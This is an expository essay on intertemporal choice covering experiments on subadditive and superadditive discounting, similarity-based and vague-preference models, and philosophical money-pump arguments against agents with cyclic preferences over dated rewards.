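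Other experiments suggest that discounting also depends on when a wait begins. Keren and Roelofsma reported in 1995 that most people preferred 100 guilders now to 110 in four weeks, but 110 guilders in thirty weeks to 100 in twenty-six. Both waits last four weeks, so Read's formula can't explain the difference. Scholten and Read reply that several studies failed to find this effect reliably, and that the studies that did find it show only a special attraction to immediate payment. But in an experiment of their own, people discounted more over waits that began in one week than over equally long waits that began in fifteen weeks, and neither involved immediate payment. Wording may explain some of the disagreement. Scholten and Read later noted that the effect appears mostly in studies that describe times as delays, such as "in 1 year", and mostly disappears in studies that give calendar dates.

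Subadditivity can produce Keren and Roelofsma's pattern if people instead discount every reward back to one reference time in a single step, as in al-Nowaihi and Dhami's framework. If the reference time is today, $120 in eight months is worth $96 and $145 in sixteen months is worth $104.40. The agent then ranks $145 first, $100 now second and $120 last, which is not a cycle.

This agent may still change its mind if the reference time moves forward with the calendar. After eight months, the $120 is due immediately and the $145 is worth only $116, so the agent prefers the $120. The same two discount factors produce a cycle if the agent compares rewards over the wait between them, but a preference reversal if it discounts everything back to the current date.

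The agent with a single reference time also becomes more patient when we delay both rewards equally. It is indifferent between $80 now and $100 in eight months. If we delay both by eight months, the $80 is worth $64 today and the $100 is worth $72, so the agent prefers to wait for the $100. al-Nowaihi and Dhami prove that this always happens when discounting is subadditive and the discount factor for a wait doesn't depend on when the wait begins.

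### When short waits reverse the effect

Scholten and Read suspected that people would discount superadditively when waits were short compared with the extra money on offer. They took the idea from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on gambles, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Many participants preferred the larger prize in each neighbouring pair but the better chance of winning between the two extremes. They gave little weight to each small difference in probability but more weight to the total difference.

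For their first experiment, Scholten and Read asked 120 students at the London School of Economics to choose between pairs of payments drawn from £500 in one week, £525 in two, £550 in three and £575 in four. They expected students to accept a one-week wait for £25 more often than a three-week wait for £75. Of the 120 students, 84 were transitive, mostly because they always chose the earlier payment or always the later one. Twelve had superadditive cycles, compared with about seven expected if the intransitive students had answered at random. Five had subadditive cycles, the number expected by chance. Scholten and Read call the result significant, but its p-value of 0.06 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

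Their second experiment gives better evidence because it measured how much compensation students wanted for waiting. A computer adjusted hypothetical payments until each student was nearly indifferent between them. Scholten and Read analysed 42 of the 53 students, after excluding 4 who refused to wait even on very generous terms and 7 who demanded more for a short wait than for a longer wait that contained it.

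On average, students wanted £542 in two weeks to give up £500 in one week. For the next two one-week waits, they wanted £530 and £532 in place of £500. Compounded, these three increases come to about 22%. But for the same three weeks as a single wait, the students wanted £679, or 36% more than £500. They discounted the whole wait more than its parts combined, which is superadditive.

The effect reversed over a longer period. Students wanted £1,029 to wait seventeen weeks instead of taking £500 at the start. To wait only the last three of those weeks, they wanted £599, a rate that would compound to about £1,400 over the full seventeen. Discounting per week was therefore heaviest over waits of intermediate length.

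Scholten and Read fitted these results with a formula that allows for both effects. In al-Nowaihi and Dhami's notation, it is

F(s, t) = [1 + α(t^τ − s^τ)^ρ]^(−β/α).

The term t^τ − s^τ is how long the wait seems to the person. If τ is below 1, a week seems shorter the further away it is, so the person discounts less over later waits. The exponent ρ controls how discounting grows with the length of the wait. With time measured in weeks, Scholten and Read estimated α at 1.69, β at 0.25, ρ at 2.07 and τ at 0.77.

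They interpreted a positive α as a sign of subadditivity and a ρ above 1 as a sign of superadditivity. But al-Nowaihi and Dhami show that this is wrong. If ρ is 1 or less, discounting is subadditive over every wait, whatever the other parameters are. If ρ is above 1, discounting is not consistently subadditive, additive or superadditive. The estimate of 2.07 therefore fits an agent who discounts differently over short and long waits, but it doesn't mean the agent is superadditive in general.

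### Weighing time against money

Roelofsma and Read mostly found subadditive cycles with payments one to seven weeks away, while Scholten and Read mostly found superadditive cycles over one to four weeks. Delay length alone can't explain this difference, and the sums were also very different. To test whether the sums mattered, Scholten and Read gave 205 people two sets of choices over one to four weeks, with payments that rose by about 5% per week in both (*The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, 2010).

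| Payments | People with a superadditive cycle | People with a subadditive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| $510 to $590.40 | 44 | 17 |
| $26.40 to $30.60 | 25 | 29 |

The same person could have both kinds of cycle in one set of choices. With large payments, superadditive cycles were clearly more common than subadditive ones. With small payments, the difference between 25 and 29 could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that higher stakes encourage superadditive cycles, but only weak evidence that low stakes encourage subadditive ones.

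A formula that assigns one factor to each wait can't capture this effect, because the factor would have to depend on the money at stake. Scholten and Read therefore proposed the trade-off model, in which people compare the difference in money directly with the difference in time. Someone choosing between x at date s and a larger prize y at a later date t waits for y if

Q_X(v(y) − v(x)) > Q_T(w(t) − w(s)).

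The functions v(x) = ln(1 + ax)/a and w(t) = ln(1 + bt)/b, where a and b are positive, convert money and delay into subjective amounts. Because both are logarithmic, an extra $10 matters less when the sums are large, and an extra month matters less when both dates are far away. Q_X and Q_T each multiply one of the two differences by a low weight if it is below some threshold, and by a higher weight if it reaches the threshold. The thresholds depend on whether the options' amounts or their dates look more alike.

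This can explain two further results. Scholten and Read asked 196 people to choose between $100 in 19 months and $118 in 22 months, and 60% chose the $100. When the choice was between $100 in 16 months and $136 in 22 months, 62% chose the $136. In the trade-off model, the $18 difference may be small enough to get the low weight, while the $36 difference gets the high one.

Hyperbolic discounting can't explain someone who switches in this way. A hyperbolic discounter who refuses $18 to wait from month 19 to month 22 must also refuse $18 to wait from month 16 to month 19, because they discount the earlier interval at least as heavily. If they have diminishing sensitivity to money, they must prefer $118 in 19 months to $136 in 22, because the second $18 is worth less to them than the first. By transitivity, they must then prefer $100 in 16 months to $136 in 22.

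With larger sums the pattern reversed, even though the waits were long. Of 233 people, 60% preferred $10,250 in 24 months to $8,250 in 12 months, but only 48% preferred $10,250 in 36 months to $6,250 in 12 months. Many would wait one year for an extra $2,000 but not two years for an extra $4,000, so a year can evidently count as a short wait when enough money is at stake.

Ok and Masatlioglu's general model requires a given wait to affect every prize in the same way. The formulas for discounting by intervals fit this model, but a model whose weights depend on the stakes doesn't. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami argue that an earlier version of the trade-off model is equivalent to discounting with a factor of e^(−Q(w(t) − w(s))), where Q is an increasing function. This factor depends only on the dates s and t.

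### How often individual people have cycles

Most of these experiments asked each person each question only once, and researchers often combined the answers of different people. Both practices can make cycles seem more common than they are. Someone with transitive preferences can produce a cycle by answering one question carelessly. A group can also have a cycle when none of its members do. Suppose three people rank the rewards from the earlier example as follows, from best to worst:

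- $100 now, $120 in eight months, $145 in sixteen months
- $120 in eight months, $145 in sixteen months, $100 now
- $145 in sixteen months, $100 now, $120 in eight months

Each person's ranking is transitive. But two of the three people prefer $100 to $120, two prefer $120 to $145, and two prefer $145 to $100, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Researchers can avoid both problems by asking each person the same questions repeatedly. They can then test for stochastic transitivity, which concerns how often a person chooses each option. The weak form requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. A Bayesian analysis of individuals' repeated choices found that violations of weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity were all rare. Scholten (2017) responds to that analysis in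 *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*. *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice* also reports no systematic violations of transitivity.

The evidence for subadditivity itself is stronger. A 2017 study by Dohmen and colleagues, cited by al-Nowaihi and Dhami, found subadditive discounting in large representative samples. The finding held after the researchers allowed for doubts about whether delayed payments would arrive, for the curvature of utility and for changes in time preferences.

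These results are compatible, because people can discount subadditively and still answer a particular set of questions transitively. They might discount every reward back to today, or the amounts offered might fall outside the range that produces a cycle. In the example with $100 now and $145 in sixteen months, an experimenter who offered $110 or $130 in eight months would find no cycle. A trader who knew the person's discount factors could offer $120 instead and produce one.

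## Choice by similarity, and preferences too vague to be transitive

Someone offered $467.00 on one day or $467.39 on the next will probably take the earlier sum because the two amounts look the same, without working out a discount factor for the extra day. Rubinstein (2003), in *Economics and Psychology*, argues that people make many choices over time by looking for similarities like this, and proposes a three-stage procedure.

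1. If one reward is both larger and earlier than the other, choose it.
2. If the dates look similar but the prizes don't, choose the larger prize. If the prizes look similar but the dates don't, choose the earlier date.
3. If the first two stages haven't settled the choice, use some other criterion.

People reach the third stage when both attributes look similar or when neither does. Rubinstein doesn't specify what they do there.

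### Impatience today and patience next year

Choosing by similarity can explain why someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in a year and a day over $100 in a year. Today and tomorrow look different to them, while the two distant dates look much the same. Their choices also depend on how they compare the amounts.

If $100 and $110 look different to a person, they take the $110 when both dates are a year away, because only the prizes differ noticeably. When the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, the dates look different too, so the person chooses by the third stage. They take the $100 if their rule for that stage is to get the money sooner.

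If the amounts look similar, the person takes the $100 today at the second stage, because only the dates differ noticeably. When both payments are about a year away, the dates look similar too, and the person takes the $110 if their rule is then to get more money.

Neither explanation uses a discount function. But in each case the second stage settles only one of the two choices, so the procedure predicts this pattern only if we add a suitable rule for the third stage.

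*Similarity Judgments, Violations of Stationarity, and Reflection Effects in Intertemporal Choice* (Leland, 2000) fills this gap by assuming that people who reach the third stage choose at random. In one example, people choose between $20 in one month and $25 in two months, and then between $20 in eleven months and $25 in twelve. If they judge dates by their ratio, one and two months look different, but eleven and twelve look similar. Someone who also finds the amounts different chooses at random in the near pair and always takes the $25 in the distant pair. Someone who finds the amounts similar always takes the $20 in the near pair and chooses at random in the distant pair. On average, half of each group would switch from $20 in the near pair to $25 in the distant pair, and nobody would switch the other way.

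Leland's model also covers payments people must make. Someone who finds $20 and $25 similar, but delays of one and two months different, would rather pay $25 in two months than $20 in one.

### Rubinstein's experiments

Rubinstein looked for choices that no hyperbolic discounter could make. In the first experiment, in autumn 2002, 456 students in Tel Aviv and Princeton each answered one of two questions, assigned at random. One group chose between $467.00 on 17 June 2004 and $607.07 on 17 June 2005, and 55% chose to wait. The other group chose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 on 17 June 2005, and only 46% chose to wait.

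A hyperbolic discounter who won't wait one day in June 2005 for 39 cents won't wait a day for 39 cents at any earlier date either, because they discount earlier days at least as heavily. This assumes that an extra 39 cents is worth no more to them when the sum is larger. Adding up the 365 days, they must refuse 365 × $0.39 = $142.35 for waiting the whole year, so they must also refuse the $140.07 on offer. Everyone who would wait the year should therefore also wait the day, but more students chose to wait the year than the day.

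No student answered both questions, so the experiment can't identify anyone who made both choices. If the two groups were alike, at least 9% of students would have made both. Rubinstein puts the probability of the result at about 3% if the students chose at random, so the result is fairly weak evidence.

The other two experiments asked some of the same people both questions. Students in a politics class at Princeton answered online in two rounds, two weeks apart, and 81 took part in both. In the first round, students chose between two schedules of four payments. One schedule paid $1,000 each time, and the other paid $997 each time but one month earlier. Only 34% preferred the earlier schedule. In the second round, students chose between just the last payments of the two schedules, and 54% preferred $997 on 1 November to $1,000 on 1 December.

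A hyperbolic discounter who gives up $3 to get the December payment a month early should do the same for each earlier payment. Of the 81 students, 19 gave up $3 for the single payment but not for each payment in the schedule of four. Six did the opposite, which hyperbolic discounting allows. Carelessness alone would have produced about as many switches in each direction. Rubinstein's explanation is that the two lists of dates looked similar, while the difference between $997 and $1,000 was more noticeable across four payments than in one.

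In the third experiment, the students imagined buying a stereo. They could delay a $960 purchase from day 60 to day 61 for a $2 discount, and 43% refused. They could also delay a $1,080 purchase from the next day by 60 days for a $120 discount, and only 31% refused. A hyperbolic discounter who refuses $2 for the one-day delay on day 60 must also refuse $120 for the earlier 60-day delay. But 20 of the 81 students refused the $2 and accepted the $120, while 10 did the opposite.

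### Rival explanations of the results

Subadditive discounting can explain the first and third experiments equally well. Read and Roelofsma argue that people are less patient per unit of time over shorter waits, whenever these occur, and both experiments compare a one-day wait with a much longer one. Read's formula for the discount factor is e^(−k(t − s)^p). With time in days, k = 0.001 and p = 0.9, a person offered $467 needs at least $467.47 to wait one day instead, and about $572 to wait a year. They therefore refuse to wait a day for an extra 39 cents but agree to wait a year for $607.07. Exponential discounting is the case where p = 1, and 0.9 is close to that, so even a small amount of subadditivity is enough.

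The experiment with four payments is better evidence that people choose by similarity. Every payment moves by one month, so a person who discounts by the length of the wait has no reason to treat the schedule differently from the single payment.

Rubinstein's explanations also rely on conflicting assumptions about dates. To explain why people are more patient about distant rewards, Rubinstein assumes that a year looks similar to a year and a day. But in the first experiment, Rubinstein suggests that students took $467.00 a day earlier because the sums were similar. The second stage gives this answer only if 16 and 17 June 2005 looked different, although both were more than two and a half years away. If they looked similar, the students chose at the third stage, which is unspecified. A theorist who can decide afterwards which dates look similar can make the procedure fit almost any result.

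### Asking people what looks similar

Stevens (2016), in *Intertemporal similarity*, points out that Rubinstein never measured similarity directly. In three experiments, Stevens had participants choose between dated payments and then rate pairs of amounts and pairs of delays as similar or different. Stevens used some of the choices to estimate each person's discount function, then tested how well different models predicted the rest.

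The first experiment used real payments and had 64 participants in Germany. Six discounting models correctly predicted 70.5% to 74.2% of choices, and 77.0% to 79.2% when Stevens used them only for the third stage of Rubinstein's procedure. Leland's rule of choosing at random predicted 69.4%. When a participant had rated exactly one attribute as similar, similarity alone predicted 85.7% of choices, compared with 64.9% for the standard hyperbolic model.

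In the second experiment, 62 students in Nebraska chose between $7 and a later $10, with delays of 18 to 309 days. Stevens picked the delays so that most hyperbolic discounters would always wait for the $10, but the students chose it less often as the delays increased. Adding an initial similarity check to the hyperbolic model improved its accuracy by 23 percentage points.

In the third experiment, with 68 students and hypothetical money, checking for similarity first helped much less. It raised the hyperbolic model's accuracy from 65.6% to 68.7% when the students were to receive money, and made no clear difference when they were to pay.

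These results support the idea that people compare attributes first and discount only when that fails. But participants rated similarity after choosing, so they may have adjusted their ratings to match their choices. The similarity models also had an advantage because they used each person's ratings as well as their choices.

A remaining question is why some dates look similar and others don't. *Optimal similarity judgments in intertemporal choice (and beyond)* (2019) assumes that attention takes effort, and works out when telling two dates or two prizes apart is worth that effort. *Evolution of similarity judgements in intertemporal choice* (2014) applies the same idea to natural selection and derives preference cycles as one result.

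### How similarity leads to a cycle

Similarity can explain the cycle with which Ok and Masatlioglu introduce their theory, where a person prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. Suppose that dates one week apart look similar to this person, but dates two weeks apart don't, and that all three prizes look different. At the second stage, the person then chooses $200 next week over $100 today, and $250 in two weeks over $200 next week. That stage doesn't settle the choice between $100 today and $250 in two weeks, because both the prizes and the dates look different. If the person chooses the $100 at the third stage, the three choices form the cycle.

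The third stage could be exponential discounting. With a factor of 0.6 per week, the three rewards are worth $100, $120 and $90 today, so an exponential discounter would rank the $200 first, the $100 second and the $250 last. The similarity judgment reverses only one of these preferences. The person ignores the extra week and so prefers $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, which completes the cycle.

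If each later reward is larger, and anything between two similar amounts or dates looks similar to both, then any cycle among three rewards depends on the third stage. If the second stage selects the earliest reward over the latest, their prizes must look similar, so the middle prize looks similar to both. The second stage then can't select the middle reward over the earliest for its larger prize, which a cycle in this direction requires. The same argument, with dates in place of prizes, applies to cycles in the other direction. Rubinstein acknowledges that the third stage is likely to conflict with what the first two stages imply by transitivity.

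Small differences in time lead to superadditive cycles like this one, but small differences in money can lead to subadditive cycles, the kind that Roelofsma and Read found most often with payments of 7 to 10 guilders. If payments one guilder apart look similar and their dates look different, a person takes the earlier payment from each neighbouring pair. But if 7 and 10 guilders look different, the person chooses between them at the third stage, and may take the 10.

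### Rewards too vague to compare

*A Vague Theory of Choice over Time* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) puts the stages in the opposite order. The agent first tries to weigh the prize against the delay, and turns to a single attribute only if this fails. Because it judges each prize together with its delay, it may be able to tell $1 million from $1.01 million today, but not if both are thirty years away.

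In the simplest version, the agent discounts exponentially with a factor δ, and a prize's utility is its amount. At the first stage, it prefers (x, t) to (y, s) only if

δ^t x > δ^s y + σ,

where σ is a positive threshold. If neither reward beats the other by more than σ, Manzini and Mariotti call the pair *vague*. Vagueness is not indifference, and is closer to what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap.

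The first stage is quasitransitive. If A is worth over σ more than B, and B is worth over σ more than C, then A is worth over 2σ more than C, so the agent prefers A to C. But vagueness is not transitive, because two differences that are each below σ can add up to more than σ.

Mathematicians call a preference with one fixed threshold a *semiorder*. In an *interval order*, the threshold can differ from one option to another. Manzini and Mariotti's general model is an interval order, in which the agent prefers (x, t) to (y, s) if

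u(x, t) > u(y, s) + σ(y, s).

We can picture each reward as an interval that starts at its utility u and has length σ. A person prefers one reward to another when the first reward's whole interval lies above the second's. In a semiorder, all the intervals have the same length.

Manzini and Mariotti give an example that no fixed threshold σ fits. An agent prefers a large prize today to the same prize tomorrow, and prefers the prize tomorrow to the prize the day after. With a fixed threshold, the first and last of these rewards must differ in value by more than 2σ. But the agent can't compare a smaller prize tomorrow with either the first or the last, so its value must be within σ of both, which means the two differ by at most 2σ. An interval order avoids this contradiction by giving the smaller prize a longer interval.

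### A secondary criterion and its cycles

When an agent's preferences are too vague to rank two rewards, it needs another rule to choose between them, and Manzini and Mariotti consider two. Under *outcome prominence*, the agent takes the larger reward, or the earlier one if they are the same size. Under *time prominence*, it takes the earlier reward, or the larger one if they arrive on the same date.

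The table shows three rewards that Manzini and Mariotti use to illustrate cycles, with their discounted values at date 0 for two discount factors. Suppose σ is 1.2 in both cases.

| Reward | Value if δ = 0.8 | Value if δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 at date 1 | 6.40 | 7.84 |
| 9 at date 2 | 5.76 | 8.64 |
| 10 at date 3 | 5.12 | 9.41 |

With δ = 0.8, the discounted values of neighbouring rewards differ by 0.64, so both pairs are vague. The first and last differ by 1.28, just over the threshold, so the agent prefers 8 at date 1 to 10 at date 3. Under outcome prominence, the agent prefers 9 at date 2 to 8 at date 1, and 10 at date 3 to 9 at date 2. These three strict preferences form a superadditive cycle. The cycle comes from applying the first stage and the secondary criterion in sequence, since neither has cycles on its own.

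The more patient agent, with δ = 0.98, prefers 10 at date 3 to 8 at date 1, because their values differ by 1.57. Its preferences over the neighbouring pairs are again vague, so under time prominence it takes the earlier reward from each, which gives a subadditive cycle.

Outcome prominence also makes the agent more patient about distant rewards. Manzini and Mariotti's example has a discount factor δ = 0.7 and a threshold σ = 1. The agent prefers 9 now to 10 in one period, because 9 is more than 7 + 1. If both rewards are delayed by two periods, their values fall to 4.41 and 3.43. The difference of 0.98 is below the threshold, so the pair is vague and the agent takes the 10. With a fixed threshold, any preference for a smaller, earlier reward eventually reverses if both rewards are delayed long enough, because discounting shrinks the difference between their values towards zero.

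Under time prominence, delaying both rewards can only move the agent from the larger reward to the earlier one. Experiments usually find the opposite change, which is why Manzini and Mariotti prefer outcome prominence in an earlier version of the paper (2004). But outcome prominence with a fixed threshold can't produce Roelofsma and Read's subadditive cycles, because an agent that takes the larger reward whenever the comparison is vague takes an earlier, smaller one only if it is worth over σ more. Time prominence fits these cycles, so each rule matches only one of the two findings.

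The fixed threshold also makes the agent less patient when the stakes are higher. If we double the prizes in the last example, the agent prefers 18 now to 20 in one period, and still prefers 18 when we delay both by two periods, because the difference between their discounted values has doubled to 1.96, above the threshold of 1. In most experiments, however, people are more patient about larger sums. Manzini and Mariotti suggest making the threshold proportional to the prize. Doubling every prize then doesn't change the agent's choices, which removes the wrong prediction but doesn't explain why people are more patient about larger sums.

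Manzini and Mariotti also describe a "now or never fallacy", in which someone acts too early for fear that they will otherwise keep putting it off. The agent with δ = 0.8 and σ = 1.2 can fall into it if it measures delays from the current date. At date 1, it prefers waiting for 9 at date 2 to taking 8 immediately. But at date 2, it will compare the 9 with 10 at date 3, which has a discounted value of 8, find the pair vague, and wait for the 10. At date 1, the 10 is worth only 6.4, so the agent prefers the 8 to the 10. If it foresees its later choice, it takes the 8 immediately, even though it would rather have the 9.

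## Money pumps against cycles over dated rewards

Subadditive discounting, similarity judgments and vague preferences can each give an agent a preference cycle over dated rewards. A trader can profit from such a cycle if the agent accepts every trade it likes at the time. The trader's advantage is less obvious when the agent knows all the offers in advance, but philosophers have designed several money pumps to show that the trader can still profit.

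### A circuit of contracts

The subadditive discounter described earlier applies a factor of 0.8 to any eight-month wait and 0.72 to any sixteen-month wait. Because its preferences form a cycle, a trader can move it from $100 now to $145 in sixteen months, then to $120 in eight months, and back to $100 now.

The agent gains at each step by its own valuation. The $145 is worth $104.40 now, 4.4% more than $100. The $120 is 3.4% more than the $116 that the $145 is worth at month eight, and $100 is 4.2% more than the $96 that the $120 is worth now. The trader can keep almost all of each gain. The three ratios of new to old value multiply to 0.72/(0.8 × 0.8) = 1.125, whatever the dollar amounts, so the trader can take up to 1 − 1/1.125, or about 11%, of the prize in one circuit.

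In practice, the agent would receive the $100 before the trading had finished, but the trader can avoid this by using contracts for payment in 1, 9 and 17 months. The agent's preferences are stationary, so adding a month to every date leaves its rankings unchanged. If its preferences are also time invariant, they are time consistent, and the rankings stay the same while the trading goes on.

The table shows a circuit in which the trader keeps nearly the whole margin each time.

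| The agent gives up | It would accept anything above | The trader offers |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in 1 month | $138.89 in 17 months | $139 |
| $139 in 17 months | $111.20 in 9 months | $111.30 |
| $111.30 in 9 months | $89.04 in 1 month | $89.10 |

The agent now holds a contract for $89.10, due on the same day as the $100 it started with. The trader can repeat the circuit immediately, and after six circuits the agent could hold a contract for only about $50. A forum post, *Money pumping*, calls a pump strong if the trader can repeat it immediately. In a weak pump, some of the agent's holdings may have come due during the trading, so the trader has to wait for a new opportunity.

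The trader profits here by reducing the prizes instead of charging a cash fee for each trade, like the dean's $20. A fee would combine a payment today with a later reward, and models of single dated rewards don't specify how an agent values that combination.

Another forum post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, objects that the agent's preferences might be too weak for it to pay even the smallest available sum. This trader avoids that problem by having margins of several dollars. More generally, a trader needs to charge for only one of the three trades and can offer the other two for free, as long as the agent strictly prefers to make them.

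### What an agent with foresight does

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees the whole series of trades coming can refuse to take part. This objection matters because, as Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight*, anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader, so such a loss is no sign of irrationality. A convincing pump has to work on an agent that knows everything the trader plans to do.

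Suppose the trader announces three offers: the $145 contract for the $100 one, then the $120 contract for the $145 one, then a $99 contract for the $120 one. The $99 is due on the same day as the $100, and trading stops if the agent refuses any offer. An agent that compares only the start and end of the series sees that it would lose a dollar and refuses the first trade.

A sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices, instead uses *backward induction*. It works out its last choice first and then reasons back to the present.

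1. At the third offer, it would take the $99, because the $120 is worth only $96 at that date.
2. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between keeping the $145 and ending up with the $99. It prefers the $145, so it would refuse.
3. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between the $100 and the $145, and it takes the $145.

The agent makes one trade that it likes and then stops. The trader trying to exploit it does badly, having in effect borrowed $100 for sixteen months at about 32% annual interest.

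### A trader who repeats every offer

Until the late 1990s, many philosophers thought that foresight protected agents with cyclic preferences from money pumps. Rabinowicz had argued for this view, but in 1997 he found a pump that works on a sophisticated agent. It changes one feature of the standard pump by having the trader repeat any offer that the agent refuses.

Suppose there are three rounds. In each round, the trader offers the $145 if the agent holds the $100, the $120 if it holds the $145, and the $99 if it holds the $120. In the last round, the agent accepts whatever the trader offers, because no more offers will come and it prefers the new contract to the one it holds.

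In the second round, the agent accepts the offer whether it holds the $145 or still holds the $100. If it holds the $145, accepting the $120 leads to the $99 and refusing leads to the $120, and it prefers the $99. If it still holds the $100, accepting leads to the $120 and refusing leads to the $145, and it prefers the $120.

In the first round, then, accepting leads to the $99 and refusing leads to the $120. The agent accepts, makes all three trades and loses a dollar. Refusing an offer would have left it one step behind in the cycle, with a contract it likes less, instead of letting it keep the $100. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the charges never reverse a preference.

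The weakness of this argument is that the agent has to trust its own rationality even after it has made a mistake. The agent uses backward induction to conclude that it should accept the first offer, which requires predicting what it would do if it refused. But refusing would be irrational, and an agent that had just made one irrational choice might well make another.

Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose the agent believes that if it took the $145 in the first round, it would irrationally keep it. It also believes that if it refused, it would choose rationally and end up with the $120. Since it prefers the $120 to the $145, it should refuse. Taking the $145 would therefore be a mistake, so the agent expects to act irrationally later only if it has already acted irrationally. These beliefs are consistent, and an agent that acts on them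 pays nothing.

### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, solve this problem by changing the order of the offers. In their pump, the agent keeps its original contract until it accepts an offer, and accepting any offer ends the trading. With the subadditive discounter, the trader could publish this list:

1. $89.10 in 1 month
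2. $111.30 in 9 months
3. $139 in 17 months

The agent holds $100 due in one month and can keep it by refusing all three offers. But if it reached the third offer, it would accept $139 in seventeen months, which it values at $100.08 in one month. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the $139, and the agent prefers the second offer's $111.30 in nine months. Refusing the first offer would lead to that $111.30, which it values at only $89.04 in one month, so it accepts the first offer of $89.10 in one month. The agent loses $10.90 in a single trade, even though it knew every offer in advance.

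This result requires the agent to trust its own rationality only after rational choices. Suppose it could rationally refuse both of the first two offers. It would then still be rational at the third offer, so at the second it would expect to take the $139 later. But it prefers the $111.30 to the $139, so refusing the second offer would be irrational. If refusing the first offer is rational, the agent must therefore take the $111.30 at the second. But it prefers the $89.10 to the $111.30, so refusing the first offer is irrational too.

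The trader can take more by making the list of offers longer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a list that lets the trader extract over a million dollars from an agent whose preferences stay the same when prices change slightly. The subadditive discounter meets this condition because the same discount factors apply to large and small prizes. With thirty offers, which go around the cycle ten times, the trader could get the $100 contract for about $31.

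A cyclic agent can also miss out on money when nobody is trying to exploit it. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a problem of this kind, in which foresight leads the agent to defeat its own aims. Suppose an agent with $100 due in one month can exchange it for $124.90 in nine months, then exchange that for $156 in seventeen months, and then exchange that for $112 in one month. Refusing any exchange ends the series. At the last step the agent would keep the $156, because it is worth $112.32 in one month to the agent. Foreseeing this, the agent would keep the $124.90 at the second step, because it prefers that to the $156. But the $124.90 is worth only $99.92 in one month to the agent, so it keeps the original $100. Accepting all three exchanges would have given it $112 on the same day.

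### Which assumptions hold for dated rewards

Gustafsson lists the assumptions behind the simpler pump, and most of them suit dated rewards well. The agent must be willing to give up a small part of a prize for an option it prefers, as the subadditive discounter is. The trades must also be possible in the required order. Contracts for later payment make this easy, unless the agent's preferences form a cycle only when one payment is immediate. The trader would then have to finish trading before the agent received that payment.

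The argument also assumes that the agent chooses at each point by comparing only what it can still get. Resolute agents, which keep to a plan, don't choose this way. A less drastic response is that $99 is a worse outcome when the agent could have kept $100. Gustafsson objects that if we can redescribe outcomes this freely, no series of choices will count as irrational. Redescribing outcomes this way also requires the agent to care about something besides the prize and its date, so its options would no longer be dated rewards in the usual sense.

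The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended a policy called self-regulation, under which an agent avoids, if it can, any choice that might lead to an outcome it would not pick from the full list of outcomes. The $99 is such an outcome, because the $100 is better and is preferred to everything the $99 is preferred to. A self-regulating agent therefore refuses the first offer.

Gustafsson replies that self-regulation doesn't answer the argument that refusing is irrational, and also gives a pump that works on self-regulating agents. In a version with dated rewards, the agent starts with a ticket that pays $100 in one month, $120 in nine months or $145 in seventeen, each with a one-in-three chance. The trader offers to exchange it for a ticket that pays $99, $119 or $144 on the same dates. If the agent refuses, it finds out what it has won and gets a second offer.

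| Prize won | Second offer |
|---|---|
| $100 in 1 month | $143 in 17 months |
| $120 in 9 months | $98 in 1 month |
| $145 in 17 months | $118 in 9 months |

The agent would accept all of these offers, so refusing the first exchange gives it equal chances of $98, $118 and $143. Each is a dollar less than the corresponding prize on the trader's ticket, so the agent accepts the first exchange and pays a dollar for nothing. Self-regulation doesn't help, because both of the prospects it can actually expect are worse than its original ticket. This pump requires stronger assumptions, because the agent needs preferences about lotteries as well as dated rewards. But the assumption about lotteries is modest. It is that equal chances of better prizes are better than equal chances of worse ones.

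Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids backward induction by giving the agent one unit of each good at the start. With dated rewards, the agent would start with all three contracts, for $100, $120 and $145. The trader offers another $145 contract for the $100 one, a $120 contract for a $145 one, and a $99 contract for a $120 one. The agent prefers to accept each exchange whatever it does about the other two, so it doesn't have to predict its later choices. It ends up with contracts for $99, $120 and $145.

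This argument works less well for dated rewards. It requires the agent to rank two contracts the same way whatever else the agent holds, and Dougherty acknowledges that this limits the argument's scope. Three contracts with different dates form a stream of payments, and people's choices between streams often violate this requirement, as Loewenstein and Prelec found with restaurant dinners. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that the agent's first choice might affect its later ones, and then the agent can't treat the three decisions separately.

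### Exploitation that an agent can refuse

In all of these pumps, the agent has a strict preference that seems to require each trade. Gustafsson calls such a pump *forcing*. In a *non-forcing* pump, the agent may rationally take every step, but it may also rationally refuse at least one of them.

Preferential gaps give rise to non-forcing pumps. Suppose an agent can't compare $20,000 in fifteen years with $5,000 next year, and changing either amount by a few hundred dollars doesn't make them comparable. It might exchange the $20,000 for the $5,000, and then the $5,000 for $19,900 in fifteen years, losing $100. But it might stop after the first trade, which would leave the trader with a different contract and no clear profit.

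Gustafsson argues that a trader can turn this into a forcing pump. The agent holds the $20,000 contract, and the trader makes up to four offers. As before, accepting one ends the trading.

1. $19,900 in fifteen years
2. $19,800 in fifteen years
3. $5,000 next year
4. $4,990 next year

At the last offer, the agent might keep the $20,000 or take the $4,990, because it can't compare them. Refusing the $5,000 at the third offer could therefore leave it with the $4,990, which is worse, but couldn't lead to anything it prefers, so a cautious agent takes the $5,000. At the second offer, it would then choose between $19,800 and $5,000, and might choose either. Refusing the $19,900 at the first offer could therefore lead to something worse, but not to anything it prefers. The agent accepts the $19,900 and loses $100.

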